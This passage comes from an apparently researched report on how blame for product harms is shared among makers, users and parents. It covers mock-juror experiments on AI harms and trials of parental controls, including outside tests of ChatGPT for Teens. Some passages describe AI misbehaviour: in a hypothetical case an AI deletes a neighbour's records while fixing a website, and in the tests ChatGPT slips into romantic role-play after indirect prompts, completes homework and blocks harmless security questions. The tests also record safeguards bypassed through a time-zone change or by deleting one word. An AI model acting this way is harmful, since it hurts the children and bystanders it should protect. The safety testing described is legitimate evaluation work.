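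The New Mexico judge accepted a version of Meta's argument when he did not restrict infinite scroll. His ruling protects Meta from unfair competition, but if judges in later cases against TikTok and YouTube reason the same way, each company will keep the feature because the others have it. To avoid this, a judge could order a change that takes effect once a fixed share of the market is under similar orders or after a set number of years, whichever comes first.

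### The Uvalde families' lawsuits

In May 2022 an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Two years later, in linked lawsuits in Texas and California, victims' families sued Daniel Defense, which made the rifle; Activision, which publishes the *Call of Duty* games; and Meta, which owns Instagram. The families argued that the game had introduced the gunman to the rifle, that Instagram had exposed him to Daniel Defense's marketing, and that the company had courted young buyers like him.

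Each company can point to the other two, to the gunman, and to the police officers who waited more than an hour before confronting him. For legal protection, Daniel Defense can also cite the 2005 immunity law, Activision can cite *Brown*, and Meta can cite Section 230. At a July 2025 hearing in Los Angeles, Meta's lawyer argued that the families had not shown that the gunman ever read the gun maker's posts.

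That is a fair point about causation, and Activision has a better one, because many millions of people play *Call of Duty* and almost none of them shoot anyone. The families would have to prove each company's contribution separately, since combining three weak causal links does not make any of them stronger. But a company can sometimes remove a small risk very cheaply. After the 2012 Sandy Hook shooting, Electronic Arts, one of Activision's main competitors, said it would stop signing licensing deals with gun makers. This reduced its commercial ties to the gun industry but changed little for players, because the guns stayed in its games.

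## Experiments and surveys on blame

A trial cannot show whether blaming the user changed the verdict, because no jury hears the same case both with and without that argument, but experiments can vary one thing at a time. In one recent experiment, some people who blamed an AI system shifted that blame to its user or its victim after learning that a machine cannot bear legal fault. Other experiments show that industry statements make people less sure of a product's dangers. Researchers disagree about whether such statements also weaken support for regulation, and most of their evidence comes from climate policy.

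### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four invented lawsuits, each over a loss of $100,000. In the full version of one of them, the cloned-voice case, a fan makes fake recordings of the woman crying for help and posts them on a forum, where a stranger finds one and uses it to trick her husband. The company's AI tool made one of the recordings and ordinary software made the others, and nobody can tell which one the stranger used.

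In the second case, a friend gives a man with a kidney condition an AI-written diet plan and adds his own advice to fast. The man follows both without seeing a doctor, although the plan includes a warning that people with kidney conditions should see one first, and the fasting puts him in hospital. In the third, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trains its AI on the file, and strangers later get the chatbot to reproduce long excerpts. In the fourth, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from a server the two men share.

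The jurors divided the fault three times. They first split 100% of it among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person, and they split the fault among the other three. Finally, they learned which liability rules applied and divided the fault again, while an on-screen calculator showed how much each defendant would owe.

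In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in almost 40% of their verdicts on the novel and the deleted records, where the AI had clearly contributed to the harm, but in only 10% to 16% of verdicts on the other two cases. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted records and nothing to the company, reasoning that the company had not been directly involved in the deletion. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI tools they used themselves were barely more inclined to blame the AI.

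### Where the machine's share went

Three jurors each began by assigning 10% of the fault for the leaked novel to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. They then redistributed the AI's share in different ways. The last two columns of the table show what the company would owe if the editor had no money and the author's own fault reduced the award.

| Juror | Author | Company | Editor | Company owes under several liability | Company owes under joint and several liability |
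|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B raised each remaining party's share a little, keeping their proportions about the same. Juror C cut the company's share from 40% to 30%, although there was now more blame to divide among the remaining parties.

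Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI to anyone other than the company. Leakage occurred in 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI if Juror B's approach counts as leakage, and in 27% if it counts as neutral. Under the first count, the victim alone received extra blame in 23 verdicts, the user alone in 31 and both in 17.

The lower figure is a better measure of how many jurors became more lenient towards the company, because a juror who raises everyone's share by the same proportion has not become harsher on the victim compared with the company. The higher figure rests on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer answers for an employee, which is a reasonable view of the law. Even the lower figure may be too high. No comparison group simply divided the fault a second time, so some jurors may have changed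 their minds at random.

Some of the shift in blame was also justified. The percentages that Nguyen and colleagues report imply that 25 of the 97 verdicts came from two cases in which the evidence did not support blaming the company. In one, the diet plan itself was safe, and in the other, nothing tied the company's tool to the scam. Jurors who moved blame to the user in those cases were following the evidence. Other jurors blamed the company on principle. One wrote that if a machine cannot be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden."

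Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when companies and users are careless with generative AI. The table shows how far this would help. Compared with Juror A's verdict, Juror B's costs the author $8,000 under several liability but only $2,000 under joint and several liability. Juror C's costs him $25,000 under several liability and still $15,000 under joint and several liability, because the proposal cannot restore what he loses through his own share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal could also burden small developers.

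The jurors were hardest on the man with the kidney condition, assigning him 64% of the fault on average, although the researchers had written the facts to suggest about half. In most states, he would collect nothing at that level. He had ignored a plain warning, and cigarette makers similarly used the warnings on their packs to argue that smokers were at fault. But no juror saw a version without the warning, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made.

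Jurors were better at ranking the parties than at choosing percentages. When one party had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if they had assigned the same shares at random. When two parties had the same duties and abilities, jurors put them within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. A jury may therefore be right that the company was more at fault than the user but far off on the percentages, which determine how much the company pays.

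### What jurors did when they knew the rules

Jurors who know that a victim who is 50% to blame collects nothing might adjust their findings to avoid that result. One juror lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% after learning the rule, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for the whole award, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the novel safe, which the case description did not mention.

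Such changes were rare. After learning about a rule with a threshold, jurors crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%), compared with 2.3% among jurors who learned only rules without thresholds. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect individually. Together they raised the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favours the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 7.6 points.

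If real jurors behave this way, a defence lawyer who persuades them to put half the blame on the user gets the full benefit of the cut-off. But real jurors may protect victims more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries in states with a 51% cut-off were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than juries in states without one, though the cases that reach trial in those states may differ in other ways. The experiment was also a weak test of contributory negligence, because only 23% of the relevant verdicts put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, low enough that a small change could have saved the claim.

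Each juror had a university degree and read a single paragraph alone, with the facts already settled. The jurors heard no witnesses and did not deliberate. Most importantly, no company lawyer argued to them that responsibility was shared. The experiment shows how people divide blame before anyone tries to persuade them, and a trial could push them in either direction. The Los Angeles jury heard at length about the plaintiff's troubled family and still put all the fault on Meta and YouTube.

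### Blame for machines and for companies

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a similar pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its maker. For example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. They did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety practices. The driver was careless, so the problem was mainly how much of the blame she received.

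Experiments give this idea mixed support. In research that Nguyen and colleagues review, Edmond Awad and others found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Matija Franklin and others later found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations they tested. Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti gave people stories based on real AI failures. When a story described a moral violation, readers thought the AI had acted more wrongly but did not think worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. That result is closer to the judgement of the juror who blamed the AI and cleared the company.

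In *Business on Trial* (2000), Valerie Hans found no support for a simple version of the common theory that juries make companies pay because companies are rich. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, the jurors she studied held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and they were also more suspicious of injured individuals. These attitudes help explain why tobacco lawyers fought so hard over whether a trial would be about the company or the smoker.

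### Industry messages about risk

*Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) reports five randomised trials of messages about smoking, alcohol, sugary drinks and fossil fuels. The trials tested "alternative causation" arguments, which suggest that something other than the product may be causing the harm. About 3,300 people read a message from an industry-sponsored organisation, and about as many read one from an independent organisation. According to SPECTRUM, the research group that led the study, the messages were real and the readers did not know who had written them.

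People who read the industry messages had 1.6 times the odds of being unsure of the product's risk or confident of something false, compared with people who read independent messages (margin of error from 1.28 to 1.99). For example, if 30% of the people who read independent messages were unsure or mistaken, about 41% of those who read industry messages would be. The effect was largest among people who said they knew little about the subject, whose odds were 2.24 times as high, compared with 1.28 times among those who felt very knowledgeable.

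The trials measured beliefs about danger, so they cannot show whether readers also blamed users more. Doubt about a product's danger can still reduce the maker's incentive to make it safer, and it weakens any later claim by the maker that customers knew and accepted the risk. The trials are also limited because people read a single message and answered immediately. In ordinary life they also hear from doctors, journalists and friends, and the effect of one message may fade.

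### Whether individual remedies weaken support for regulation

Firms that describe responsibility as shared usually offer users something to do, such as changing a setting or making a budget. Critics fear that these offers make rules for the firm seem less necessary, an effect researchers call crowding out. In 2022, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued more broadly that corporations promote measures aimed at individual behaviour (the "i-frame") to hold off measures that change the system people live in, such as taxes and bans (the "s-frame"). They also argued that behavioural scientists have unintentionally helped corporations do this.

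Loewenstein and two co-authors tested part of this idea in six survey experiments in 2019. In the first, 70% of people supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy offered. Support fell to 55% when they could choose the tax, a plan that automatically enrolled households in green electricity, or both. In a later experiment it fell from 45% to 26%. People seem to have treated the easy climate measure as a substitute for the costly one. They were not simply reluctant to choose two policies, because offering an automatic pension plan in place of the electricity plan left support for the tax unchanged at 44%.

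Graduates of a public policy school showed the same effect. Of those who considered the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the electricity plan first. But in a close repeat of the first experiment, with four times as many people, support fell only from 72% to 63% in the group that saw the same description of the tax. That drop could have been chance. Across all the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider fairly small.

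The last of the six experiments also tested a remedy, which was to tell people how little the electricity plan would reduce emissions. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the plan first. When they first learned how little the plan would do, support for the tax was 72%, and they liked the plan almost as much as before. If this carries over to product safety, a firm could offer parents an optional time limit without weakening support for regulation, as long as it admitted how little the limit achieves.

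Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, in *Costly Distractions*, came closer to measuring blame. They argue that individual and systemic solutions compete for people's limited attention. In five experiments, people read about either individual or systemic solutions to a problem. Those who read about individual solutions held individuals more responsible relative to governments and rated systemic measures as less effective. The pattern appeared for climate, personal finance and health.

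Other researchers have looked for crowding out and not found it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, ran experiments with 303 people in Iran and more than 900 in Australia. In the first, one group rated ten climate policies of which eight were individual, and another rated ten of which eight were systemic. The second showed each group only one kind of policy, all about energy, to make crowding out as likely as possible. Whichever policies people saw, they supported systemic measures and held governments more responsible than individuals. They also saw little conflict between the two kinds of policy. These findings limit how general the effect can be, but they do not show that the earlier results were wrong, because the experiments were not exact repeats of the earlier ones.

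Who appears to pay may explain the disagreement. *Moderating spillover*, a 2021 article, reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour reduced support for climate policy only when the researchers described the policy's costs as falling on individuals rather than industry. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, whereas voters see a rule that makes a chatbot safer as mostly costing the company. Crowding out may therefore be weaker for product safety than for carbon taxes. However, the 2019 experiments provide little evidence for this explanation, because describing the tax as more painful lowered overall support for it without making the crowding out worse.

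Experiments also capture only a few minutes of someone's thinking, but a study described in Anthropocene Magazine's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause* (2026) followed people for four years. Those who did more for the climate in their own lives also supported climate policy more. But when someone began doing more one year, their support for policy did not change the next. The researchers concluded that personal action and policy support both reflect values people already hold. The article adds the condition that nobody should present small personal efforts as the whole solution. A company that answers every proposed rule by pointing to its parental controls comes close to doing that.

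### The dispute over real policymaking

Cass Sunstein replied sharply to Chater and Loewenstein in *Behavioral Science in the Administrative State* (2023), calling the crowd-out effect "nonexistent". Sunstein is a Harvard law professor and a leading advocate of "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing options. He worked on more than 2,000 regulations in the US government and knows of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals stopped a systemic one, though he allows that a few may exist. He thinks individual measures more often encourage systemic ones, because a label or a warning alerts officials to a problem. Many countries that tried to nudge smokers to quit also taxed cigarettes and banned smoking in public places.

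Sunstein also argues that survey experiments don't support any conclusions about real policymaking. Answering a survey takes little effort, but a law has to get through lobbying, committees and elections. He doubts that the United States lacks a carbon tax because the oil company BP promoted personal carbon footprints. Cherry and Kallbekken (2023) take a milder position, agreeing that individual measures are not enough but arguing that they can make systemic measures more feasible and effective, especially as parts of a single package.

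Sunstein is right that a drop in survey support does not show that any law failed. But his experience is mainly of officials choosing among policies, and tools for individuals can also block regulation in court. The video-game industry's age ratings helped to do this in *Brown*, a ruling that did not depend on public opinion. An industry can also persuade a legislature without changing what most voters think. So even firm evidence that tools for individuals do not reduce public support for regulation would not show that the shared-responsibility argument has no political effect.

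### Who people think should be responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts who should address 24 kinds of risk, including fraud, false information and weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). They also rated how vulnerable each group was.

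| Group | Typical responsibility | Typical vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 | (varied by risk) |
| People affected by AI who may not use it | 2–3 | 4–5 |

Users were about as vulnerable as other affected people, and the experts gave them at most moderate responsibility. One expert wrote that making affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability." Another compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing false information but the platforms are "the best point of intervention." That expert did not deny that users share responsibility but still concluded that the platforms should do the most to address the problem.

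The experts rated each group separately instead of dividing 100% among them, so they could give both developers and governments close to the maximum. Separate ratings suit a question about duties better than a jury's percentages do. The ratings support a developer's claim that governments must act too, but give much less support to a claim that users should.

The survey defined responsibility as a combination of a group's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm, so a high rating for governments does not mean that experts think governments cause most of the harm. The panel was not a cross-section of the public, and people willing to complete three rounds of questions about AI risk may worry about it more than most. Ordinary users could not prevent many of the 24 risks, such as new weapons or the concentration of power. The experts might have given families a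 larger role if asked about one teenager's use of a chatbot.

In 2023, Gabriel Lima and others asked members of the public who should pay when machines cause harm. Nguyen and colleagues report that respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

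## Trials of the tools given to users and parents

A parental control can fail to protect a child in three ways. Parents may not turn it on, which the maker can fix by turning it on for everyone. The tool may not work even when it is on, in which case turning it on for everyone achieves nothing. Or the harm may reach the child by another route, such as a second account, and then even a perfect version of the tool would not prevent it.

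A maker can fairly criticise a parent for ignoring a tool only if the tool would have helped. In trials, free gun locks and screen-time limits that adults set for themselves have done well, but gambling slogans and tobacco companies' advice to parents have not. The evidence on parental controls for social media and chatbots is thin.

### Tobacco companies' advice to families

In the late 1990s cigarette companies began paying for television advertisements against teenage smoking. Some told teenagers not to smoke, and others urged parents to talk to their children about smoking. *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) used television ratings to estimate how many of these advertisements the average teenager saw in each of 75 American media markets. It compared these estimates with school surveys of 103,172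 students between 1999 and 2002.

The advertisements aimed at teenagers generally had no benefit, and those aimed at parents may have done harm. Wakefield and colleagues found that among students in grades 10 and 12, who are mostly 15 to 18, each additional viewing of an advertisement aimed at parents was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month (margin of error 4% to 19%). If 25% of students smoked, one more viewing would correspond to about 27% smoking. Older teenagers may have taken the advertisements to mean that smoking was for adults and forbidden to children.

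The study was not randomised, and the companies may have advertised more where teenagers were already more inclined to smoke. The study adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertisements, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. Two federal health institutes and a private foundation paid for the study.

The companies may also have had a different aim from parents. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* quotes the researchers as saying that Carolyn Levy, who ran Philip Morris's youth programmes, admitted in testimony that the aim was to delay smoking until age 18. A campaign could achieve that and leave the company with just as many adult customers.

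Other campaigns have done better. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) compared Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" with the "truth" campaign, which attacked the industry's marketing. The study followed 16,327 students in seven communities from 2000 to 2002. Students who remembered seeing more of "truth" were less likely to start smoking. Those who remembered more of "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to say they would smoke soon, though no more likely to start.

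Memory is a weak measure of exposure, since teenagers who already dislike smoking may pay more attention to advertisements against it. The researchers had planned a stronger test that gave some communities extra "truth" advertising, but the extra advertising barely changed how many students noticed the campaign. More than half of the original students dropped out of the survey. One of the four researchers worked for the foundation that ran "truth".

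In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017) followed 5,185 young people and linked a later advertising campaign by the Food and Drug Administration to lower odds of starting to smoke. Some of the researchers worked for the agency. Fees on tobacco companies paid for this campaign too, but the companies did not choose the message, and control of the message may matter more than the source of the money.

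### Gambling slogans and spending limits

For several years British betting advertisements carried the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", with the word "fun" in larger letters than the rest. It came from the Senet Group, which large bookmakers had set up. In 2019 psychologists at the University of Warwick offered 506 football fans a series of small bets. Those who saw the slogan bet 41% of the time, compared with 38% for those who did not. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign that the slogan reduced betting. The same team later tested the slogan with online roulette and again found no evidence that it protected anyone.

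The Senet Group objected that it wanted regular gamblers to reflect on their habits, and had not expected them to abandon a bet on the spot. An experiment that lasts a few minutes cannot rule out a slow effect, but the industry had little evidence of one.

Spending limits should work better than slogans because a limit can stop the next bet, but the first difficulty is getting people to set one. In an Australian trial with about 32,000 betting customers, fewer than 1% of those who were sent messages about limits set one. In a Finnish trial, about 45% of new online customers set a limit when asked about one around the time they registered or first deposited money, compared with 7% of customers who received no prompt.

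Over the next three months, however, the two Finnish groups lost about the same amount. The researchers measured losses on the same site, so customers moving to another casino cannot explain this. More likely, many people chose limits above anything they would have lost anyway.

Norway has tried loss limits that customers do not choose. It removed slot machines from shops and other public places in 2007, and its state gambling company later introduced terminals that required a personal card. These blocked further play once someone had lost 400 kroner in a day or 2,200 in a month (then roughly $70 and $400). Surveys found less gambling after the old machines disappeared, with little sign of people switching to other games. But the new terminals were less intense than the old machines, and no comparable region kept the old rules, so nobody knows how much the preset limits contributed. Such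 limits also restrict people who can easily afford to lose more.

### Gun lessons and gun locks

The National Rifle Association's Eddie Eagle programme teaches young children what to do if they find a gun: stop, don't touch, run away, and tell a grown-up. Researchers have tested such lessons by leaving a disabled gun where a child will find it and watching through a hidden camera or one-way mirror.

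In a 2004 trial with 31 children aged four and five, those who took the Eddie Eagle lessons could recite the rule but did not follow it when they found a gun and thought they were alone. Children who rehearsed the steps with an instructor did well in role-play, but many of them also failed the realistic test. Results improved when a trainer stepped in after a child failed and had the child practise the right response on the spot, though this takes far more work than a classroom lesson.

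Older children can learn from a much simpler tool, a short video. In a 2023 trial, Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman of Ohio State University showed 226 children aged eight to twelve a one-minute video about either gun safety or car safety. A week later, pairs of children played in a room with two disabled handguns in a cabinet.

| What the child did | Car-safety video | Gun-safety video |
|---|---|---|
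| Told an adult about the gun | 11% | 34% |
| Touched a gun | 67% | 39% |
| Pulled a trigger | 30% | 9% |

This is a large effect for a one-minute video, and it contradicts the view that gun education is useless. But about one in eleven children who watched the video still pulled the trigger. Few parents would rely on the video alone if the gun were loaded, and the National Rifle Association also tells owners to keep guns out of children's reach.

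Gun locks target the adult's behaviour instead of the child's. In a trial at 137 American paediatric practices, some doctors talked to parents about gun storage and gave them free cable locks. Six months later, the share of gun-owning families who said they used such locks had risen by about 10 percentage points. The share fell by about 12 points among families whose doctors had discussed something else. An Alaskan trial installed gun cabinets in homes. After a year, 35% of those homes had an unlocked gun, compared with 89% of homes still waiting for a cabinet.

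The cabinets seem to have succeeded because families did not have to choose, buy or install them. This made them close to a default protection, although someone still had to lock them. Neither trial was large enough to measure an effect on shootings, and neither compared locks with guns that a small child could not fire.

A lock can also fail because a child knows where the key is. In a 2006 survey of gun-owning families in Alabama, 39% of parents who said their children did not know where the guns were had a child who said they did know. These parents were mistaken about their own homes, not refusing to share responsibility, and a safety feature inside the gun would have made their mistake less dangerous.

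### Parental supervision on social media

Few families use the supervision tools that social media firms offer. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, and that few of the supervising parents had changed any settings. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in 2024 that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's Family Center. Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States.

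Default settings reach many more people than optional tools. Instagram introduced automatic teenage accounts in 2024, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Some teenagers may have avoided them by giving a false age, and the figure would not include those users. Even so, the change gave some protection to children whose parents did nothing.

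In 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked with university researchers and child-safety groups to test 47 of the 53 safety features Meta listed for teenagers on Instagram. They concluded that most were ineffective or no longer existed, and that some reduced harm but had notable gaps. Only eight worked fully as intended, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*.

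Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said that teenagers in the restricted accounts saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. Both sides could be partly right. A count of features gives equal weight to minor and vital ones, so eight good features could prevent much of the harm if they were the vital ones. But test accounts can reliably show that a promised feature is missing, and parents who relied on that promise when setting up their child's account would have no way of knowing it was missing.

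The internal Meta survey that the Los Angeles jury heard about raised a different doubt, about whether supervision helps even when parents try. It found no link between how closely parents monitored their children and how well the children could regulate their attention, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*. The American Bazaar reported that the findings covered controls such as time limits and restricted access. Meta ran the survey, called Project MYST, with the University of Chicago during the 2023–24 school year, and it covered about 1,000 teenagers and their parents. Lawyers also presented it at the New Mexico trial.

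Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist, told the New Mexico jury that heavy users were more likely to have parents who were trying to supervise them. The state paid her $1,000 an hour to testify as its expert. This is good evidence against the idea that heavy use mainly reflects lazy parenting, but weaker evidence that supervision does nothing. Parents often step in because a child already has a problem, just as people who take cough medicine cough more than people who don't. Supervision could help and still be more common among heavy users, so headlines like ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) overstate what such a survey can show.

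Meta has not published the study. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), Meta accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of citing its internal documents selectively. Publishing the whole study would let other researchers judge whether the lawyers did.

A randomised trial avoids the cough-medicine problem, and one found that limits can work. In a study of about 2,000 American adults, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants an app that let them set daily limits on their own phone use. Those who could set limits cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over about three months, though nobody paid them to use the limits. The participants were adults who had volunteered and often wanted to use their phones less, so a teenager whose parents impose a limit might respond very differently.

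A default can also be too weak to have much effect. In 2023 TikTok gave teenagers a 60-minute daily limit that they could bypass with a passcode. Internal documents in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company describe a test in which average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok accused the state of quoting its documents out of context. Bansal and Hendrix report that Meta's settlement with the states includes prompts called "productive pauses". The TikTok figures suggest that these prompts will reduce use much less than the two-hour limit, which only a parent can remove.

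### ChatGPT's tools for families

OpenAI gives teenagers some protections automatically and offers others only to families that link a parent's account to the teenager's. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* to apply the automatic protections to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The teenager must agree to the link and can undo it at any time.

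Outsiders do not know how many families have linked accounts. Torney and Radesky listed this as an open question in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, when the teen version launched in August 2026. They added that parental controls on social media had not helped most families, because people did not understand or adopt them.

The largest outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance which mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor.

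| Protection | What the family must do | Result after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing sexual or romantic role-play | Nothing | Refused direct requests, but sometimes played a partner after indirect ones |
| Offering a crisis resource | Nothing | Did so for 74% of prompts that called for one |
| Moving minors out of adult accounts | Nothing | Never happened in about 1,000 prompts over seven days |
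| Quiet Hours, which block the app | Set a schedule | Worked unless the teenager changed the device's time zone |
| Study Hours, which start chats in tutoring mode | Set a schedule | The teenager could leave by deleting one word |
| Alerts to parents | Link accounts | None from more than a dozen new accounts |

The automatic protections did not clearly work better than the ones that families must set up. Quiet Hours, which parents set, was among the most reliable features in the test. The failure to automatically detect minors in adult accounts was among the most serious failures, since it leaves a child without any of the teenage protections. In one such account, ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, but the account did not change.

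News reports focused on the parental alerts. Tech Times UK put the most striking figure in its headline, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), but nobody would want a separate alert for every prompt. Both alerts in that part of the test came within an hour of the testers raising the subject.

The result for the new accounts is more worrying. Testers posed as four teenagers in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that linking can take several hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. The institute then found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, about the time OpenAI had told it the process takes.

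The institute suspects that alerts depend more on weeks of troubling conversations than on the severity of a single message. That would be a serious flaw, because a child's first mention of suicide may be the one that matters most. But other differences could also explain the results: the accounts that produced alerts had been linked for much longer, and at least some were paid, whereas the new ones were free. A better test would be to link a new account, wait a week and then begin the conversation.

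Alerts seem to have become faster. In a November 2025 test, they took from one day to more than two days, or never arrived, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI now says it is committed to sending them within an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, but says they have no influence over its results.

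Alerts also cover fewer dangers than a parent might assume. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) tested seven kinds of risk and found occasional alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy violations. OpenAI promises alerts only in certain high-risk situations, so these gaps are not a malfunction, but a parent who receives no alerts can conclude little from their absence.

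OpenAI has published one result of its own, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that the reminders work, because many of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway. OpenAI could easily measure their effect by withholding the reminder from a random sample of long conversations. The outside testers saw only two reminders in almost 2,000 prompts, and none in three-hour sessions that they split across several chats.

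In the institute's homework tests with tutoring mode off, a reminder suggesting the mode appeared 91% of the time. The reminder worked as designed, but ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time, compared with about 80% of the time before the launch.

### What families can decide better than makers

The case for leaving some choices to families holds even if these tools work imperfectly. A single default has to suit both a sheltered 13-year-old and a 17-year-old about to leave home, and the institute found no difference in how ChatGPT treated the two ages. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) argues that parents' wishes may depend on the details of a conversation, whereas most existing controls only set whether, when and where a child can use AI. Strict defaults can also block too much. The study of OpenAI's alerts found that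 ChatGPT's filters blocked some harmless requests, including questions about basic computer security.

A firm can respect these differences and still set protective defaults. Instagram starts with restricted accounts that a parent can loosen. ChatGPT, by contrast, leaves long-term memory unrestricted for teenagers unless someone changes the setting. Brendan Bouffard of the children's advocacy group Fairplay called such choices "a major gap in safety" (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

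Teenagers' interests also do not always match their parents'. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Adds New Safeguards* notes that parents with linked accounts cannot read their child's chats. This limits what parents can catch, but teenagers who expect their parents to read their chats may stop asking for help. OpenAI similarly defends its slow linking process by saying that a mistake could connect a child to the wrong adult.

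Sometimes a parent is the wrong adult to alert. One of the institute's invented teenagers, Amara, is a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father and says he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. No alert was sent, which the institute counts as a failure, but an alert could endanger a real child in her position. A hotline number in the reply would help her without involving her father. In the institute's tests on suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave a hotline number before the teen version launched, and 77% did afterward.

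## Product safety when liability rules change

Manufacturers do not always change their products when liability or safety rules change. The clearest example of a redesign came from regulation. In 2004 New York began requiring cigarettes to go out when left unsmoked, and companies that had resisted the idea for decades began selling them there, while still selling the old kind in other states. The evidence on lawsuits is thinner and more mixed. Moderate liability seems to encourage research, but very high liability seems to discourage new products. One study found that accidents fell after Congress exempted manufacturers from most lawsuits over older small aircraft.

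### How researchers isolate a law's effect

Suppose injuries fall from 100 to 80 a year in states that change their law, and from 100 to 90 in states that don't. The second group suggests that injuries would have fallen by 10 anyway, so the change in law may have prevented the other 10. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the change in law. Researchers can also use it to compare products that a law covers with products it doesn't.

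What researchers count also matters, because injuries can fall when users become more careful, even if the product stays the same. A redesigned product can also fail to reduce injuries.

### Pilots and drivers who bear more of the cost

Small aircraft last for decades, and until 1994 American manufacturers could be sued over almost any plane they had ever built. Congress then barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. The 18 years started over for any new part, but only for that part, and people injured on the ground could still sue. The limit applied immediately to about two-thirds of the fleet, and to each remaining plane once it passed 18 years.

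Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) used the age limit to test whether pilots and owners take more care when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

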